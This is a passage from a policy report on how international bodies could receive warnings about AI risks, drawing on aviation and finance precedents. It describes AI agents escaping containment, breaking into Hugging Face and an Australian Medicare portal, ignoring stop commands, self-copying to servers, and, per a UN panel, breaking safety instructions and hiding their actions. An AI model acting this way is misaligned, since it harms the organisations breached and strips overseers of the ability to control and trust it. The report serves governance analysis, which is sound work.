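For some AI risks, ICAO's handling of security would be a better example to follow than its handling of safety. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes a separate procedure for weaknesses in protection against attacks. ICAO shares these concerns with governments through a secure website, because publishing them could help an attacker. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 suspected security concerns before ICAO had posted them on that website. A warning about the power-grid model would need similar secrecy until operators had protected their equipment.

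An AI version of the audits would be harder to set up. States have signed agreements that require them to answer ICAO's questions, and failing to reply can itself lead to a safety concern. No comparable agreement lets an international body check how the United States or China supervises AI developers. Even in aviation, states asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits planned for 2022 to 2024.

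### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

Suppose evaluators at the AI Office find that a model can significantly help a person with ordinary laboratory training make a dangerous virus, but nobody has fallen ill. The WHO is the natural body to notify, because its rules cover events that could lead to disease. It could ask countries to watch for unusual outbreaks and check their stocks of vaccines and treatments. It does not need the model's answers to do this, and the AI Office should not send them.

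The WHO could not test the model or require the developer to change it. The developer might also be based in the United States, which is no longer a WHO member.

The Biological Weapons Convention addresses the cause of the danger more directly, since it obliges each party to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. But only a state can complain to the Security Council about a breach, and it would have to accuse another government of failing in this duty. That government could reply that the company sells a general-purpose product that nobody has used to make a weapon. The convention has no scientific inspectorate to settle the dispute.

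The AI Office would therefore need to divide the task. It could notify the WHO so that health services can prepare, and ask the home government to deal with the model. If that government refused, an EU member state could take the matter to the Security Council, though a permanent member might veto any action.

### A failure at several air traffic control suppliers

Suppose three companies supply air traffic control centres in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia with software built on the same AI model. After an update, the software sometimes fails to warn controllers that two aircraft are too close. This case suits the sector route well because controllers can return to older procedures, national authorities can suspend the software, and EASA can take the evidence to ICAO.

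A safety recommendation of global concern would work better than a significant safety concern, which ICAO would have to open separately against each state that let its provider keep using unsafe software. According to ICAO's *Safety Recommendations of Global Concern (SRGC)*, a state can issue such a recommendation to another state's aviation authority, or to ICAO itself, about a "systemic deficiency" that is likely to recur and could have serious consequences. ICAO publishes the recommendations and the replies, so a country that uses the same software could learn of the fault before having an accident itself.

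Investigation is the weak point because states meet on average only 56% of ICAO's requirements for investigating accidents and incidents, their lowest score in any audit area. A country with few investigators might record a near miss as a controller's mistake and never examine the software. In that case, only the AI Office or the model's developer might see that the incidents in the three regions had the same cause.

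ICAO's work on AI is also at an early stage. Its 2025 Assembly called for a task force to shape safe uses of the technology, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025). A working paper ICAO published for the same meeting focused on how AI could advance the organisation's own goals. The task force could do more for safety if it also worked out how authorities should report a fault that several suppliers share.

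ICAO could not make the developer repair the model. That would remain a job for the AI Office in Europe and for the home government elsewhere. But airspace would become safer as soon as controllers stopped using the software, even if the repair took months.

### Agents outside their developer's control

The table lists no suitable recipient for cases where AI agents escape their developer's control. Suppose a group of agents copies itself to rented servers in six countries, breaks into company networks and ignores the developer's commands to stop. The agents have not attacked an aircraft, a bank or a nuclear plant, so ICAO, the FSB and the IAEA have no reason to take charge. Each might become involved if the agents reached its sector, but by then the agents would be harder to contain.

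The ITU is an unlikely substitute because it sets standards for the networks the agents use but cannot search a server or order a hosting company to shut one down. The UN's cyber directory would be more useful, because officials could use it to quickly find their counterparts in the six countries. However, governments created it mainly to prevent misunderstandings between states, and no state ordered this attack. The directory is also only a list of contacts, with no staff to investigate the agents or coordinate the response.

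National computer emergency teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, already exchange technical warnings across borders and could help to trace the servers. They could not decide whether the developer should shut down its other agents, or require it to hand over records of what the escaped agents had done. The developer's home government might have those powers, but it might also want to protect the company.

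This is a serious gap, because loss of control is one of Gomez and colleagues' triggers for immediate escalation. The AI Office could follow their rule within hours and still have nobody to refer the case to. For now, it would have to notify the home government, the countries with affected servers and the UN Secretary-General separately, and try to coordinate the response itself.

### When two regulators claim a case, or neither does

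No organisation has the authority to decide which sector body handles a case. ICAO, the IMO, the WHO and the ITU each have their own treaty and governing body. Under the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council can coordinate these agencies through consultation and recommendations but cannot give them orders. The OPCW is independent of the UN, and the FSB has no founding treaty.

The United Nations has a working group on AI that brings together more than 40 of its bodies. The group could discuss a disputed case, but it cannot bind its members. The ITU co-leads the group with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and might itself be a party to a dispute.

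The same risk can fall under two regimes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin, for example, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers it as a toxin. If an AI model gave expert help in making ricin, the OPCW would be the better technical lead because it has inspectors and access to laboratories. The WHO could meanwhile advise hospitals on treatment.

Overlap of this kind does little harm if each organisation keeps to its own field. In March 2025, ICAO, the IMO and the ITU issued a joint statement about interference with satellite navigation, which endangers aircraft and ships as well as radio services, and none of them had to give up its claim to the issue. A dispute would be more serious if one regulator wanted to publish a warning so that operators could protect themselves and another wanted to keep it secret from attackers, because someone would have to decide between them.

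The AI Office could name a lead organisation when it sends the warning. This would be quick, and the Office would know the evidence best, but the recipients could ignore its choice. The UN Secretary-General, who chairs the board of UN agency heads, could instead broker an agreement on which organisation leads. That would carry more weight with the WHO or ICAO than with the FSB, which is outside the UN.

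An agreement made in advance would be better than either. For radiation emergencies, the IAEA coordinates a joint plan that sets out the roles of organisations including ICAO, the IMO and the WHO. A similar plan for AI could name a lead organisation for each kind of risk, give priority to the organisation that can reduce the harm soonest, and specify who decides on publication. The plan would not cover every case, but officials would have fewer arguments to settle during an emergency.

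It is more dangerous when every regulator declines to handle a risk. In the case of the escaped agents, the ITU could correctly say that it does not police servers, and a national cyber contact could correctly say that no state was responsible, while the agents kept running. The AI Office should therefore remain responsible for the risk until another body accepts it in writing, and should report each refusal to EU governments so that they know which mandate is missing. The joint plan could also name a recipient for risks that fit no sector, such as a small UN office for AI warnings if the General Assembly creates one.

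## How the 2026 Hugging Face incident reached the UN

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. About ten weeks later the UN's scientific panel on AI published a report on the incident, and two days after that Sam Altman of OpenAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face spoke at the Security Council. The matter reached the UN because both companies published what they knew and the panel's experts decided to study it, though no rule had required anyone to take it there.

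### From the attack to the Security Council

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public | 10 |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that OpenAI has informed them | 20 |
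| 26 August | OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publish detailed reports | 46 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 72 |
| 23 September | The Security Council meets on AI | 74 |
| 24 November | The Commission receives replies to its formal questions | 136 |

Sources differ on when the attack began. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 11 to 13 July. Hardwareluxx gives 9 July, probably because it counts from when an agent first escaped OpenAI's test environment.

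Hugging Face went public three days after the attack ended, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it. The longest delay was the 36 days between OpenAI's first disclosure and the detailed reports. The panel's brief followed 26 days later. Establishing what had happened therefore took most of the 72 days. A UN office with a duty to respond would have waited just as long unless it was willing to act on the companies' first accounts.

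### What governments were told

OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express on 31 July. The officials did not say which day, but OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and published the finding on 21 July, so the Commission probably heard within about a day of the identification. The shortest deadline in the EU's code of practice is two days.

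The Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI on another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission's spokesman would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived, so it is unclear whether the Commission first heard of the case from the company or from the researchers' work.

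In another case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesman told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If this is right, the AI Office cannot rely on the developer to report the next incident.

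In the United States the FBI became involved, but the OECD entry does not give a date or describe what OpenAI told the agency.

The UN panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, and did not list the Commission as a source. According to Constantin, the questions in the Commission's own inquiry covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor the models' use. The replies arrived nine weeks after the brief, too late to inform it. Even if they had arrived earlier, the Commission would have had to work out whether the AI Act's confidentiality rules allowed it to share the file.

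### The UN panel's brief

The brief was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first. It uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows the system to do so. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

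The panel gives two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The AI Office could ask a developer to isolate its test systems properly and could then check that it had, but it would be much harder to verify that a training method no longer produces agents with unwanted goals. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

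According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It cautions that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. In line with the panel's mandate, it makes no recommendations, including on whether to restrict OpenAI's models, but it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

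The brief supports the case for an escalation pathway. It finds that a failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that no single developer or government sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. It also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. Collective security is the principle, central to the UN Charter, that states treat a threat to one of them as a concern of all.

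That suggestion is cautious and has no legal effect. A government could still quote the brief when asking the Council to discuss a dangerous model, and the brief would be harder to dismiss than a campaign group's report. But the more governments treat AI safety as a security question, the more AI safety issues they will take to the Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

The panel's evidence came largely from the company it was studying. OpenAI had engaged METR to examine the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was to be brief and limited to specific questions, and that METR had said explicitly that it was not a comprehensive investigation of root causes. Hugging Face's account helped to check OpenAI's to some extent. But the panel could not demand records from either company,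 so it would have had no remedy if either had withheld something important.

The panel probably took up the case on its own initiative, although neither the summary nor the press release explains how it chose the subject. Neither document mentions a request from a government, the Commission or another UN body, and according to the press release, the panel's secretariat does not direct its scientific work. France had convened the Security Council meeting on the safety risks of AI in general, so that meeting was not a referral of the case. Nobody asked the UN to decide anything about OpenAI, and nobody had a duty to respond to the brief. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the Global Dialogue, where the panel must present its findings, does not meet until May 2027. That is more than seven months after the brief came out.

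### The delay in telling Australia

Australia waited much longer to learn of a breach of its own systems. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

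OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs about cybersecurity. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, three months after the breach.

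Each of these delays needs a different remedy. A reporting deadline could not have shortened the first, because it would start only when the company learned of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A deadline would have helped with the second delay. Under a rule like the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it did. The remedy for the nine days lost inside the government is a contact point whose staff know how to handle a warning from an AI developer.

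The delay also shows that voluntary disclosure can be selective. On 26 August OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and it waited another fifteen days before telling Australia. The delay may have been innocent, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs and may have wanted to be sure of its facts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notification in future and backed mandatory reporting of breaches. That promise depends on OpenAI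 keeping it and does not bind other developers.

The Australian government did not want the news to come out too early either. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A pathway that relies on governments to share what they know would have to allow for this reluctance.

### How much depended on publicity

Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack brought other incidents to light. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing past runs in response to the attack. Without the disclosure, Australia might never have learned what had happened to its portal. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, apparently for the same reason, and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

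But publicity depends on the victim noticing the attack and being willing to talk about it. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Services Australia did not detect the breach at all, and a small hospital or water company would probably do no better. Some victims that notice an attack will keep quiet to protect their reputation.

OpenAI was quick to inform the Commission and slow to inform Australia, but two cases are too few to show how much of the difference was due to publicity and how much to law. The story was about to come out when OpenAI informed the Commission, while nobody else knew about the Australian case. The EU also had a reporting duty and was about to gain the power to fine companies, whereas Australia was still considering whether it needed further rules.

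The speed of the UN's response is equally hard to generalise from. The panel released its brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, which gave the brief an unusually large audience. If the attack had happened in October, the experts might have worked just as fast but attracted far less attention. The Council might also have met without the incident, because it had held meetings on AI in each of the three previous years.

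The damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and found no evidence of changes to its public models. Governments might react faster to an attack that cut off electricity or killed people. They might also find it harder to get information after such an attack, because a developer facing criminal charges or large compensation claims would have more reason to stay silent than OpenAI did. Undisclosed incidents are missing from the record, so the Hugging Face case cannot show what proportion of serious AI incidents reach the UN.

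### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September, two days after the Council met, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms. Either government could use such a channel to warn the other within hours, without a UN vote and without telling the other 191 UN members.

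The most obvious use of a hotline is to keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that Washington had sent them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases. He said it is currently unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

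The September agreement left most of the practical details open. InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had not specified a start date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what information each side would share. Experts suggested different triggers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings than Chan's, but also many more of them.

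Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, since neither can pass on information it does not have. They would then need technical staff to run the channel and a way to protect sensitive information. Chinese commentators have raised similar points. A commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for the two sides to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to do so.

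On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen the following week, President Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation begins, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That commitment does not settle how the incident channel would work. Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue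 for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Regional bodies have no part in the channel, which is its main weakness for them. Both governments describe a link between two states, and under their published descriptions neither the EU nor any other third party has a right to learn what passes through it. The channel might not have covered the 2026 incidents either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one American company and broke into another, so Washington would have had little reason to call Beijing. The Medicare breach took place in Australia and the misuse of DseWiki affected a German website, so both fall outside a trigger limited to resources in the United States or China.

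The EU could still benefit indirectly. If Washington made American developers report serious incidents so that it could run the channel, it would hold information that the AI Office often lacks, and the Office could ask for it. The EU could also propose a similar channel with each of the two governments. It would have something to offer in return, since it already requires developers to report serious incidents and has the power to test their models. Without such an agreement, Washington would be free to refuse the AI Office's requests, and the Commission might again learn of an incident from the press.

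## Escalation in international finance

Regional bodies have a recognised place in international finance, unlike in the US–China channel. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, and its founding law requires it to coordinate with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the FSB. Neither the ESRB nor the FSB can give orders to a bank or a government, so both rely on duties that carry no legal penalty and on the powers of the authorities they warn.

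### How the European Systemic Risk Board issues a warning

The EU created the ESRB in 2010, after a crisis in which supervisors watched individual banks but missed the risks building up between them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs the ESRB's General Board, which has 37 voting members. Most are governors of national central banks. The Commission and the EU's three supervisory authorities, which cover banks, insurers and securities markets, also have votes. Members may not hold a post in a national government or in the financial industry.

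The ESRB looks for risks mainly in data that other authorities already collect. It normally receives totals that do not identify individual banks. If it wants figures on one bank, it must explain why that bank matters to the whole system, and the relevant EU supervisory authority can send the request back for a better explanation. The ESRB and the EU supervisory authorities maintain a common set of indicators called a "risk dashboard". The board meets at least four times a year, and a third of its voting members can call an extra meeting.

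When the board finds a significant risk, it can choose between three instruments.

| Instrument | Vote needed | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Simple majority | EU bodies, member states or national authorities | Nothing specific |
| Recommendation | Two-thirds of votes cast | The same | Act or explain, within a set time |
| Confidential emergency warning | Simple majority | The Council of the EU, where national ministers sit | Consider whether to declare an emergency |

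A warning resembles a notification, and a recommendation is closer to a referral. Only a recommendation carries the duty to act or explain. Under Article 17, recipients must tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what they have done in response, and justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, but the recipient faces no fine. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to present the finding.

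The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) describes how assessors grade the replies. Full compliance scores 1 and non-compliance scores 0, with three grades in between. An authority that takes no action also scores 1 if it gives a convincing explanation. This is fair to a country that does not face the risk, but it means the system depends on assessors being able to tell a good reason from an excuse. At least two people check each reply, and no one may be directly involved in assessing their own country's authorities.

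Publication also needs a two-thirds majority. The ESRB must tell the Council early enough for the Council to react. It must also inform the recipients in advance, and they may publish a response. These precautions make sense because a public warning that banks are fragile can frighten depositors into making the withdrawals it was meant to prevent.

If the ESRB's experts conclude that an emergency may arise, they send the Council a confidential warning with an assessment of the situation. The Council, which represents elected governments, then decides whether to declare an emergency. A declaration can allow the EU's supervisory authorities to instruct national supervisors.

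The ESRB's links to global bodies are looser. Article 3 requires it to coordinate its actions with international financial organisations, "particularly the IMF and the FSB", and with relevant bodies in countries outside the EU. The article does not specify when the ESRB must contact these bodies, and an EU law could not oblige them to answer. The ESRB may invite them to its meetings, but foreign authorities cannot attend as observers when the board may discuss a particular bank or member state. Members may pass on confidential information only in summary or aggregate form.

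The AI Office could use this route for a narrow class of risks, since it belongs to the Commission, which sits on the board. If the office found that many European banks relied on one flawed credit model, the Commission's representative could ask the board to recommend that national supervisors limit the model's use. The supervisors would have to comply or give reasons. But the ESRB can address recommendations only to authorities inside the EU, not to a foreign developer or a regulator in Washington.

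### The global level

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with the IMF, other international institutions and the bodies that write financial standards. The G20 created it in April 2009. Its members pool their assessments of weaknesses such as excessive borrowing, and its chair reports the main weaknesses to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. About 70 other jurisdictions take part through six Regional Consultative Groups, according to the FSB (2026). An FSB member and a non-member jointly chair each group, so a central bank in a small economy can raise a concern without a seat on the board. The FSB has appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how these groups could contribute more.

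The FSB and the IMF run a joint Early Warning Exercise for unlikely but severe dangers. The G20 requested it in late 2008. The two organisations present their findings privately to senior ministers and central bankers twice a year, around the IMF's spring and annual meetings. The IMF concentrates on economic and financial weaknesses and the FSB on regulation. They describe how a crisis might start and spread, and what governments could do beforehand, but do not try to predict its date. Because the meetings are private, they can discuss a particular country or market without causing panic, but outsiders cannot check how often the warnings were right or whether anyone acted on them.

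This format would suit the power-grid model. Officials would only have to show that an attack was plausible and that the damage would cross borders, not that an attack was likely. They would also reach people with authority over budgets and banks, although not necessarily over AI.

The FSB checks its members mainly through peer review. Members agree to let officials from other jurisdictions examine how they apply agreed standards, and the FSB publishes the results. A poor review can embarrass a government, but the FSB has no power to punish that government. FSB reports carry a notice that the body's activities and decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

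That weakness has begun to show. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) announced that it would shift its focus from writing policy to monitoring and supporting the implementation of reforms that members had already agreed. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) said it would study why implementation of the G20's reforms had slowed. Governments seem readier to keep such promises while they remember the last crisis. Members of an AI body with similar powers might comply in the year after an incident and then lose interest.

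### The general warning of September 2022

The ESRB had existed for almost twelve years before it issued its first general warning about the EU financial system. The board decided on the warning on 22 September 2022 (Riksbank, *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system*, 2022) and published it a week later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, borrowing was becoming more expensive, and the ESRB saw a growing risk that a recession would turn into a financial crisis. It called on the financial sector to preserve or strengthen its resilience so that it could keep lending if the risks materialised.

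EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* reported that officials had heard beforehand about the risk of publishing the warning. Markets had already priced in much of the bad news, so a public warning was less likely to cause a shock but also less informative.

The warning's effect is hard to measure. It was not a recommendation, so Article 17 did not require recipients to report what they had done. Six months later, large banks failed in the United States and Switzerland, and no EU bank of similar size did. The warning may have contributed, but EU banks had been building up capital since the previous crisis and would probably have been stronger anyway. To learn whether its warnings worked, a regional AI body would need to ask recipients for a reply even when it did not ask them for a decision.

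### Credit Suisse in March 2023

The Swiss authorities had a detailed international plan for Credit Suisse's failure and chose not to use it. Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that the FSB classes as systemically important worldwide. Under FSB standards adopted after the 2008 crisis, each of these banks has a crisis management group, in which the home supervisor and the main foreign authorities prepare for the bank's failure. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, led Credit Suisse's group, which included the Bank of England and several American agencies.

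The group's plan was a "bail-in", in which FINMA would cancel the shareholders' stakes and convert the bank's debt into new shares. Investors would then pay for the rescue in place of taxpayers. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review of the episode, describes how far the preparations had gone:

- **Summer 2022:** FINMA begins intensive meetings of the group.
- **October 2022:** Customers withdraw up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day after rumours about the bank spread on social media.
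- **November 2022:** FINMA completes a first valuation for the bail-in and invites two more American regulators to join the group.
- **15 March 2023:** A second run on the bank starts, and Credit Suisse asks the Swiss National Bank for emergency loans.
- **18 March:** Group members receive near-final legal documents.
- **19 March:** The bail-in is ready, but the Swiss authorities announce that the rival bank UBS will take over Credit Suisse.

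With the bail-in, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators usually require. The foreign authorities had confirmed they would support the bail-in. The takeover chosen instead required an emergency decree to stop shareholders from voting on it, a state guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses, and very large emergency credit lines.

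The Swiss authorities worried that converting more than 50 billion francs of debt, days after several American banks had failed, could unsettle markets around the world. They also doubted that more capital alone would restore customers' trust in Credit Suisse. A takeover by UBS offered certainty before markets opened. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to experiment by becoming the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

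Her caution is understandable. The takeover calmed the markets, and UBS gave up the state guarantee that August. But the rescue exposed taxpayers to possible losses, which the international rules were meant to avoid. It also upset the usual order, in which shareholders lose money before bondholders. Shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of a riskier type of bond lost about 16 billion. The Bank of England and authorities in Hong Kong and the EU then had to reassure investors about similar bonds in their own markets.

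The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. That verdict deserves some caution because the FSB was judging its own standards, it prepared the review with the authorities involved, and its members approved the text. The review does include the awkward finding that the 13 large investors the FSB interviewed had mostly expected a bail-in and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as peculiar to that bank. A Swiss expert group likewise found that most of its interviewees considered the danger of a global crisis much smaller than the Swiss authorities did.

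The main lesson for AI is that the home government makes the final decision. Months of meetings, shared documents and foreign support did not bind the Swiss government, which chose another course over a weekend. Similarly, a crisis group for a dangerous AI model could agree that its developer should shut it down, and the developer's government could still prefer a private deal with the company. The preparation would still be useful, because it would give the government an alternative if the deal failed. Without the bail-in plan, Switzerland would have been in a weaker position if UBS had walked away.

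The American securities regulator took some time to join the group because its commissioners first had to accept the cooperation agreement. The FSB also found that foreign authorities outside the core group needed information earlier, especially in Asia, where markets open first. An AI crisis group should therefore settle its membership and confidentiality terms before an incident and keep a contact list for countries that might be affected only indirectly.

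The American bank failures that same month exposed a different gap. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the FSB's list of globally important banks, and regulators had little information to help them plan for its failure. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were due to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The authorities took exceptional measures mainly because other banks had similar business models and funding sources, and less because of the bank's size. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has a similar gap for modest models that many firms use in the same way.

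### The EU framework for systemic cyber incidents

The closest financial parallel to an AI incident is a cyberattack that hits banks in several countries at once. Like an escaped AI agent, it can spread within hours, and the authorities that understand the technical fault may not be the ones that can contain the economic damage. In December 2021 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) concluded that financial authorities might fail to coordinate in such an attack under existing crisis arrangements. It recommended that the EU's three supervisory authorities build a systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF).

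The framework connects the authorities that receive banks' incident reports under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, so that they can agree on how serious an incident is for the financial system and avoid working against each other. It does not replace those reports. For example, technical staff might want to disconnect a payment system to stop an infection, while a central bank might fear that the interruption would leave healthy banks short of cash. The framework is meant to ensure that both concerns are discussed together. It is also meant to link financial authorities with others they rarely deal with, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, and with important authorities abroad.

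The legal basis of the EU-SCICF Forum is Article 49 of DORA, and the supervisory authorities published its terms of reference on 27 January 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Terms of Reference EU-SCICF Forum* (2025). They have since set up contact points, run drills and held a workshop. The ESRB had also asked them to identify the remaining obstacles, and they delivered that report on time in July 2025.

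The ESRB's assessors graded this work "largely compliant", with a score of 0.775. The analysis of obstacles scored 0.75 and counted for 90% of the grade, and punctuality scored 1 and counted for 10%. The grade measures the quality of a report about the framework, not how well the framework would work in an attack. Authorities had not used the framework in a real incident by December 2025, the assessment's cut-off date, so the assessors found the analysis rather theoretical. They wanted more detail on how authorities would share information and how the framework would interact with existing ones. They supported a clearer mandate for it, but doubted that the report gave enough detail to justify a new law. They also called for more resources. The EBA's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* had already tied further development to the resources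 available.

Progress has therefore been slow even under favourable conditions. All the main participants are EU or national authorities, they already know one another, and a law supports their work. Four years after the recommendation, they had a usable network but little experience of using it. An AI framework that included the United States and China would have none of these advantages. It should probably start with exercises, because a simulated incident would quickly show what information each authority needed and which laws prevented others from sharing it.

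The framework could already help with some AI incidents. If an AI developer's agents disrupted payments in six EU countries, financial authorities could use it to coordinate emergency loans and public statements, but they could not make the developer stop the agents. DORA gives European supervisors some oversight of technology suppliers they have designated as critical to finance, but an AI developer may not be among them. The AI Office would need its own contact point in the framework so that it could deal with the developer while financial authorities dealt with the banks.

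### What financial bodies have done about AI

The ESRB, the FSB and the IMF began by treating AI as a source of familiar financial problems. In October 2025 an FSB report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI in finance found that their efforts were still at an early stage and that they lacked comparable data. The same month, the IMF warned that a few large technology companies had come to dominate stock indices, so disappointing profits from AI could make share prices fall sharply. In December the ESRB's scientific advisers examined how AI could amplify systemic risk, for example if many firms used similar models or depended on the same few suppliers.

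In 2026, the emphasis shifted to models with advanced cyber capabilities. After Anthropic revealed Mythos in April, the FSB's members discussed powerful frontier models at their June meeting. They noted that such models could sharply increase cyber risk, but also that security fixes "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed" (FSB, 2026). A warning about a dangerous model can therefore cause harm. If it prompts hundreds of banks to update the same software in one weekend, a faulty update could cause the kind of outage they were trying to prevent.

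The FSB took the matter to the G20 on 31 August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the group's finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI might be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He argued that this could undermine confidence in the whole financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a small number of technology suppliers, and asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) noted that the letter followed incidents in which models under test had targeted outside systems.

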